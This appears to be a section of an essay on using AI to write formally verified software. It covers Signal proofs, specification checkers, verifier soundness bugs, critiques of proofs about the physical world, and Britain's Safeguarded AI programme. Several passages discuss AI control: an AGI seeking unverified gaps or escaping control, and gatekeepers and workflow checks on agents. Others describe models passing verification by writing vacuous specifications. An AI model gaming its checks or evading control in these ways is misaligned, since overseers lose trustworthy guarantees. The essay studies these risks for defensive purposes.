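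In November, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind published *AlphaProof Code*, with proofs for much of what Signal Shot had set out to cover. They verified the security of one-to-one chats in libsignal, the reference implementation of the Signal protocol. Their proofs cover the handshake that opens a conversation and the mechanism that keeps changing its keys. They also connect these guarantees to the real code, which is the aim of Signal Shot's second stage. The team worked on the compiled machine code, so nobody has to trust the compiler or a translation from Rust into Lean, though they do have to trust a formal description of how the processor behaves.

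The proofs assume an attacker who can control the network and the servers, and can steal long-term keys or everything one party's program has stored. Among other things, they show that earlier messages stay secret after such a theft. According to anoni.net's *Machine-checked proofs for Signal's one-to-one chats* (2026), five people finished the work in four weeks and wrote none of the proofs by hand. The team also put two long-repaired flaws back into a copy of the code, and the system proved both versions insecure. It found no new flaws in the parts it verified. The project did not cover group chats, the servers, key generation, or attacks that measure a device's timing or power use.

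The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean, roughly 250 for each of the 26,000 or so lines of specifications and processor description that people have to trust. Schneier (2026), in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI*, quotes DeepMind's statement that human experts reviewed every specification. AI has therefore taken over nearly all the proof writing here, but this still leaves people with considerable work. LinearSearch needed three postconditions, while a reader who wants to know what DeepMind proved about Signal has to read a text the length of several books.

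Groups other than DeepMind are doing this too. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes verified code for two cryptographic standards, with agents writing proofs in Lean. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026) used Aristotle and Aleph to help prove production cryptography correct. Cryptography is a favourable case because published standards define in detail what much of the code must do, whereas software such as a company's booking system has no published standard.

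### Why theorems are different

By autumn 2026 AI systems were also proving famous open problems in mathematics, with Lean checking the proofs. Lean checks proofs about programs in the same way, but according to Lummis's announcement, the methods behind the mathematical results do not transfer directly to programs. Tan gives three reasons why.

Mathematicians usually start with a statement that others have already agreed on, whereas programmers often have to work out a program's specification while writing the program. There is also much less verified code than formal mathematics for models to learn from. And the possible ways to write a program and prove it correct are less orderly than the steps of a mathematical proof.

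Specifications for mathematics and software differ in degree. In the Liquid Tensor Experiment, a project to check a difficult modern theorem in Lean, expert mathematicians needed a month just to translate the statement of the main intermediate result. But they knew what the theorem meant before they started, while an app's developers may still disagree about what it should do when a customer cancels late.

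The mathematical results show that models can find difficult arguments, while the Signal proofs are better evidence that models can verify large programs. Together, these results suggest that premise 2 holds for software with a precise specification. But Tegmark and Omohundro also want proofs about physical devices and about algorithms extracted from neural networks, and none of these results covers either.

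### The two programmes compared

Amin wrote a benchmark with Tegmark, but she is not an author of Tegmark and Omohundro's 2023 paper, the guaranteed safe AI paper or the vericoding paper. Her work on the benchmark doesn't commit her to Tegmark's plans for AI, and the reasons she gives for her own work are about software quality.

| | Amin | Tegmark and Omohundro |
|---|---|---|
| What is verified | Ordinary software, such as the logic of a web app | AI systems, the chips they run on and dangerous equipment |
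| Who writes the specification | People decide what they want, and agents may write the formal version | People stay in charge, with help from AI |
| Assumed adversary | Usually none; the problem is mistakes by models and programmers | An AGI more intelligent than its guards, or a person using one |
| Harm to prevent | Faulty and unsafe code spreading across the Internet | Catastrophes, such as the release of an AI-designed virus |
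| World model | Not needed for proofs about programs | Needed wherever a proof concerns effects outside the computer |

The assumed adversary makes the greatest difference, because it determines how much incomplete verification is worth. If Midspiral verifies an app's booking rules but not its emails, customers still get an app that never overbooks. Each additional proof removes some bugs, and the unverified parts are no worse than before. But an intelligent adversary will look for the unverified parts. A laboratory gains little from a provably secure DNA synthesizer if the adversary can use an unprotected one elsewhere.

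The Signal proofs fall between these cases. They assume a hostile attacker and limit what the attacker can do, but the proofs that treat the cryptography as perfect put no limit on how clever the attacker is. No strategy within those limits works, which is the advantage that Tegmark and Omohundro see in proof. The theorem does not cover an attacker who goes outside the limits, for example by measuring a phone's power use. Such a guarantee still makes a messaging app much more secure, but it may not be enough for an AGI that must never escape control.

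The two programmes are closer on specifications. Tegmark's foundation has people write them, and DeepMind had people review specifications that models helped write. Amin's company lets agents draft them and provides claimcheck to compare the drafts with plain English. In each case a person has to judge whether the formal specification expresses what was intended, though Amin expects ordinary developers to do this and Signal Shot relies largely on specialists.

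Amin's tools could also be useful to Tegmark and Omohundro even if she and they disagree about AGI. If what networks have learned is one day extracted as code, someone will have to verify that code. Tegmark and Liu already used Dafny for their extracted addition program.

### Guardians: from programs to actions

Amin's projects on agents are her closest work to the safety of AI systems themselves. The verified gate in henri decides on each action when the agent requests it. Another project, guardians, verifies workflows statically, checking the planned steps before any of them runs. Amin also has a version of guardians that uses LemmaScript.

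Checking a whole plan can catch harm that checking single actions would miss, because steps that are harmless alone can be harmful together. Suppose an agent plans to read a private file and later post a summary on a public website. A gate that checks one action at a time might permit both, if the agent is allowed to read the file and use the website. A check of the whole workflow could trace the information from the file to the website and reject the plan.

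Guardians resembles Tegmark and Omohundro's provable contracts, in which hardware permits an action only after checking a rule. It could therefore be a step from verified code towards verified AI behaviour, although it works in software and an agent with another way to act could avoid it. Its rules can also refer only to things that appear in the workflow, such as files, tools and addresses. A check could establish that an agent emails only approved customers, but proving that its advice does them no harm would still require a world model.

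## What can go wrong even when the proof is correct?

### Weak specifications

Suppose someone deletes the third postcondition of LinearSearch, which says that no earlier item passes the test. The verifier then accepts this program:

```
n := len
return n
```

Returning len satisfies the two remaining conditions, which together require only that n is len or the position of a passing item. For the list 3, 8, 5 and the test "greater than 4", the program returns 3, which should mean that no item passes, even though 8 and 5 do. The full specification allows only 1 for this list, while the weakened one allows 1, 2 and 3.

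The useless program is also easier to verify than the real search, because it has no loop and needs no invariants. A model that writes both the specification and the code can therefore pass verification more often by requiring less of the code. Erfan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *From Natural Language to Verified Code*, call this "vacuous verification" and treat it as a critical problem. They gave open models programming-contest problems in English and had them write Dafny specifications and programs. In one problem, the program has to count the whole numbers from 0 to L for which a quadratic expression is divisible by d. A good specification requires the result to equal that count. If a model required only that the result be at least 0, a program that always returned 0 would pass.

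Erfan and colleagues therefore also ran the verified programs on contest test cases. A single test could expose the program that always returns len. One model, Gemma 4-31B, produced verified programs for 10 of 11 problems, but that rate alone doesn't show how many of the specifications were worth meeting.

When training models, Tan found that they also exploit weak specifications that others have written. Loughridge and colleagues acknowledge that DafnyBench does not test whether models can write specifications. According to the newsletter *Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods?*, measuring this skill usually requires experts to compare a model's specification with a reference by hand, which has limited existing datasets to a few hundred simple problems.

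### claimcheck

Amin built claimcheck during a hackathon to narrow what Fernanda Graciolli calls the intent gap. Socket's *claimcheck* page describes how it works:

1. A person or an agent writes a requirement in English and names the Dafny lemma that is supposed to guarantee it.
2. One model translates the lemma back into English without seeing the requirement.
3. A second model compares the translation with the requirement, and confirms or disputes the match.

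Hiding the requirement matters because a model given the requirement may include it in the translation even if the lemma omits it. A later version, Socket's *lemmascript-claimcheck*, compares a function's preconditions and postconditions with a plain-English comment beside them. For the weakened LinearSearch, an accurate translation would be "returns the length of the list or the position of some item that passes". The requirement is to find the first item that passes, so the second model's comparison should show that "first" is missing.

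Midspiral tested claimcheck on 36 pairs of requirements and lemmas from five small programs. Eight of the lemmas were deliberately bogus. Some were true of any program, some had weakened postconditions, and some covered only part of the requirement.

| Method | Correct judgements | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Two passes with separate models | 104 of 108 (96.3%) | 3 |
| A single prompt, with the translation first | 31 of 36 (86.1%) | 1 |
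| Claude Code, with everything visible at once | 25 of 36 (69.4%) | 1 |

A tool that confirmed every pair would be right about the 28 genuine lemmas and score 78%, so the Claude Code version did worse than no check at all. The two-pass version clearly did better, but its accuracy doesn't show which mistakes it made. Its four errors could all have been false alarms, or they could all have been bogus lemmas that it confirmed, in which case it missed four of 24 across the three runs, or one in six. The runs used the same pairs, so they are weaker evidence than 108 different pairs would be. The tool's makers also invented the bogus lemmas, and models' accidental mistakes may be harder to spot.

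Even a perfect score would leave part of the intent gap open. claimcheck compares a lemma with a written requirement, so it cannot find a requirement that everybody forgot. The lemma's text also may not reveal a flaw in a definition it relies on. One of Socket's examples is a lemma that a counter is never negative if a condition called Inv(m) holds. If someone had defined Inv(m) so that it was never true, the lemma would be worthless but would read the same. The model that translates a lemma may also make the same mistake about its meaning as the model that wrote it. The result is therefore useful evidence for a human reviewer rather than a proof.

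### Bugs in the verifier

A soundness bug is a fault that makes a verifier accept a program that violates its specification. On Manifund, Amin reports finding soundness bugs in Java, Scala, Dafny and the proof system Twelf. In Java and Scala, the fault was in the type checker, which is supposed to ensure, for example, that a program never treats a number as text. In *Java and Scala's Type Systems are Unsound*, Amin and Tate present short programs that pass the check and can convert a value of any type to any other type, without the explicit conversion this should require. The virtual machine that runs compiled Java code did not have the fault.

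In *Testing Dafny (Experience Paper)* (2022), Irfan, Porncharoenwase and colleagues looked for such bugs by generating random programs. They needed programs whose right verdict they already knew, so they generated ones without loops or outside input, which can run in only one way. After running a program and recording its values, they could add conditions they knew to be true or false. If Dafny accepted a false condition, they had found a soundness bug.

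The team tested about 100,000 programs a day for three months and found 31 bugs. Three were soundness bugs, and eight made the verifier reject correct programs. In one of the soundness bugs, Dafny accepted a program that created an array without giving its length, which the language forbids. The team found two of the soundness bugs while testing Dafny's compilers and the third while working out Dafny's rules by hand, and none through the false conditions.

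Another 19 bugs were in the compilers, which translate Dafny into the languages that computers run. Every compiler reversed Dafny's operator for testing whether one set contains another. The verifier treated the operator correctly, so a program with a correct proof could still give the wrong answer. Irfan and colleagues submitted a patch that fixed this bug, but tools such as lemmafit still depend on a compiler. LemmaScript avoids that risk but depends on a faithful translation instead.

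Lean's small core leaves less room for such faults, but in July 2026 its developers fixed two soundness bugs in it within a week. Either bug would let a malicious program get Lean to accept a proof of any statement, true or false. Patrick Hulin found the first with help from the model GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the release notes of Lean (2026). That bug didn't affect comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs from dishonest sources, but the second did, according to the notes to the next release of Lean (2026). In the second bug, Lean's core skipped a check on certain unused parts of a definition, so it could accept an invalid definition.

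One remedy is to check each proof with several independent programs, which makes it harder to get a false proof accepted but doesn't rule it out. Lean FRO lists checkers written in C++, Rust and Lean itself, and disagreement between them can expose a bug in any of them. But Ramana Kumar, who discovered the second July bug, showed that a single proof could exploit both that bug and an unrelated one in nanoda, the main external checker. According to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug 14576*, a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, passed both Lean and a week-old version of nanoda.

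Another remedy is to verify the checker. Carneiro (2026), in *Lean4Lean*, proves parts of a Lean checker correct, and the work has exposed a soundness bug. This is realistic because Lean's core is small, but it would be much harder for Dafny, which relies on the large solver Z3.

These bugs are a minor worry for ordinary software. Triggering the second July bug required sending a definition straight to the core, past the checks that ordinary Lean code goes through, so an honest programmer was unlikely to do it. But Premise 1 has to hold for dishonest proofs too, and the adversary that Tegmark and Omohundro have in mind would search for such bugs deliberately. Hulin's discovery shows that AI can help find them, though defenders can also use AI to fix them first.

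Software can also fail in ways that do not contradict the theorem proved about it. In March 2026 de Moura presented lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib that an AI had translated into Lean and proved correct for every possible input. *Lean proved this program correct; then I found a bug*, a discussion started by bumbledraven (2026), describes two flaws found soon afterwards. One let an attacker make the program unusable, which nobody had written a specification to rule out. The other was a memory error in the C++ code that runs Lean programs, and the proof relied on that code being correct.

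### Proofs about the physical world

The lean-zip proof depended on assumptions about one piece of supporting software, but a proof that an AI system will not harm anyone has to depend on assumptions about people, machines and much else. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that such proofs are out of reach in the near term, because a proof holds for a system of symbols and the harms people fear happen in the world.

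Dickson gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to show that the onboard software would not fail because of its own bugs. The proof did not cover the landing, or even a defective transistor in the computer. According to an analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for about a fifth of the failure risk of Mars missions, so about four-fifths of the risk would remain even if the software were perfect.

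A proof about the landing would need a model of everything that affects it. Dickson thinks the model is the main obstacle for the harms that Tegmark and Omohundro want to prevent. To predict what a new virus will do to people, researchers would have to simulate it inside a human body for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Misinformation would be even harder to model. The same chatbot answer could end up in a political speech or a private email, so the modellers would not know whose minds to include.

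A model also needs data about the world's initial state. In 2024 Google researchers finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which took years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would need more than a million petabytes.

Dickson expects AI to help with proofs but sees little sign that it will soon supply such models or data. Human experts have already spent millions of hours on that work, so adding AI systems of human ability might not be enough, and waiting for superintelligence would be too late. The mathematical results of 2026 have weakened the assumption that AI will only match ordinary experts. But those results concern proofs, which Dickson had already granted AI would be good at.

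Finally, even with a perfect model, someone who receives a DNA synthesizer with a safety proof still has to know that the proof describes that particular machine, with no hidden changes or manufacturing defects. A person using a chatbot over the internet cannot inspect the system at the other end. Dickson concludes that such guarantees would require continuous physical inspection.

### Replies to Dickson

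A commenter on Dickson's essay objects that the essay attacks an unnecessarily ambitious proposal, because proving that a synthesizer will refuse to make certain known pathogens doesn't require simulating a human body. That approach works for listed pathogens, since the machine can compare each order with the list, but not for a new virus that an AI has designed, which is the case in Tegmark and Omohundro's own example.

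Dickson also says that supporters of guaranteed safe AI want zero failure rates, although Dalrymple and colleagues' framework accepts an upper limit on the probability of harm as well. Dickson's central objection still applies, because such a limit also depends on the world model.

Omohundro, who also worked on the guaranteed safe AI paper, replied that he agreed with most of Dickson's specific points but drew different conclusions. No method can verify every possible program, but engineers don't need one, because they can design systems that can be verified. Omohundro says the same applies to physical systems. Engineers already have formal models and safety rules for their fields, and physicists know the basic laws behind everyday events.

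This is a strong reply for things people build. A chip designer can leave out features that are hard to analyse, much as a programmer can write a loop with a simple invariant. But nobody can redesign the human body or public opinion to make a proof easier. Knowing the basic laws doesn't solve this either, since engineers usually can't calculate large-scale behaviour from them and rely on measurements and approximations.

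The difficulty appears even when everything involved is software. A proof can show that a program never does anything its specification forbids. Proving that the program never harms another computer would require describing every system it could reach, including unknown flaws, because a series of harmless-looking requests might trigger one of them.

In the same exchange, Omohundro described the narrower goal of protecting infrastructure against attacks by AI. The software would have no security holes, the hardware would leak no secrets, and nobody would have to prove that an AGI itself always behaves safely. This avoids much of Dickson's argument but leaves an obvious gap, since an AGI could build its own equipment somewhere hidden. Omohundro called this problem potentially huge. His long-term designs require all AI systems to run on a single proven infrastructure, and he expects the period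 before that happens to be the most dangerous.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used tool for testing software, raises a different objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. A world model only moves the problem, because developers still have to convince others that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather they studied the threats directly. Moving the problem does have some value, because it forces people to state their assumptions, and monitors can then check some of these assumptions while the system runs. This helps most when a failed assumption can be detected before it leads to harm, as it might be when a car enters heavy fog.

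Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that ordinary code will match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. If it doesn't, Tegmark's plan to replace neural networks with verified code would leave the most capable systems unverified, and developers would have a strong reason to keep using them.

Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to build verified software, and Dickson also expects such work to remain valuable. Their arguments about world models don't apply to a proof that Midspiral's booking app never overbooks a slot, because that claim concerns only data inside the program. Weak specifications and verifier bugs can undermine that proof too, and a customer can't easily confirm that the company's server runs the verified version. But Midspiral can check its own server, and any mistake is unlikely to be catastrophic.

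### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest attempt to put the guaranteed safe AI framework into practice has itself moved towards software. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) describes the £59 million programme on its *Safeguarded AI* page. David Dalrymple, the first author of the guaranteed safe AI paper, directed it when it began in 2024. The original plan was to build a "gatekeeper", which ARIA described as an AI system that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents. The gatekeeper would provide the kind of quantitative safety guarantee that people expect of nuclear power and passenger aircraft.

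The programme had three parts: tools for writing models and checking proofs, machine learning, and applications such as energy grids. In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part, for which it had reserved £18 million. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA was already more likely than not to reject every applicant.

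ARIA then dropped the second round of funding for applications that control physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. The original plan was to demonstrate a safer way to deploy AI than giving people direct access to a general chatbot. This would reduce the danger only if the riskiest systems weren't openly available, and ARIA says the pace of progress has disproved that hypothesis. If attackers can get powerful AI, it makes sense to strengthen the systems they are likely to attack. Dalrymple's first idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

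Dalrymple has since become an adviser to the programme, and Nora Ammann now directs it. In the programme's second thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann confirms that the £18 million will go to the tools. She also gives a political reason for the change, saying that countries had become less likely to agree in time that powerful AI should operate only through gatekeepers.

Some of the open problems in the thesis match the critics' objections. Ammann writes that as AI takes over more of the proofs, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", so the programme is funding better ways for people to write and inspect them. Another open problem is how someone who receives a proof can know that it applies to the system in front of them, which is Dickson's question about the DNA synthesizer.

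ARIA called off the second round of its projects to guarantee the safety of physical systems, so the programme has not shown that such guarantees work at scale. But ARIA has not reported that its teams tried and failed. The first round continued, and Ammann still hopes to reach energy, transport and medical devices later. The cancellation of the machine-learning work, if anything, supports premise 2, because ARIA expected general models to acquire the skills without special funding.

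Earlier results are also strongest in software. Ammann cites a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which verified components, including the seL4 kernel, withstood sustained attacks by testers, even aboard a manned helicopter. The proofs were about keeping intruders out of the helicopter's software, which did not require predicting how the helicopter would fly.

The political reason is more troubling for Tegmark and Omohundro than the move to software. Their plan depends on governments and manufacturers worldwide accepting proof requirements for chips and dangerous equipment, and better proof tools will not produce that agreement.
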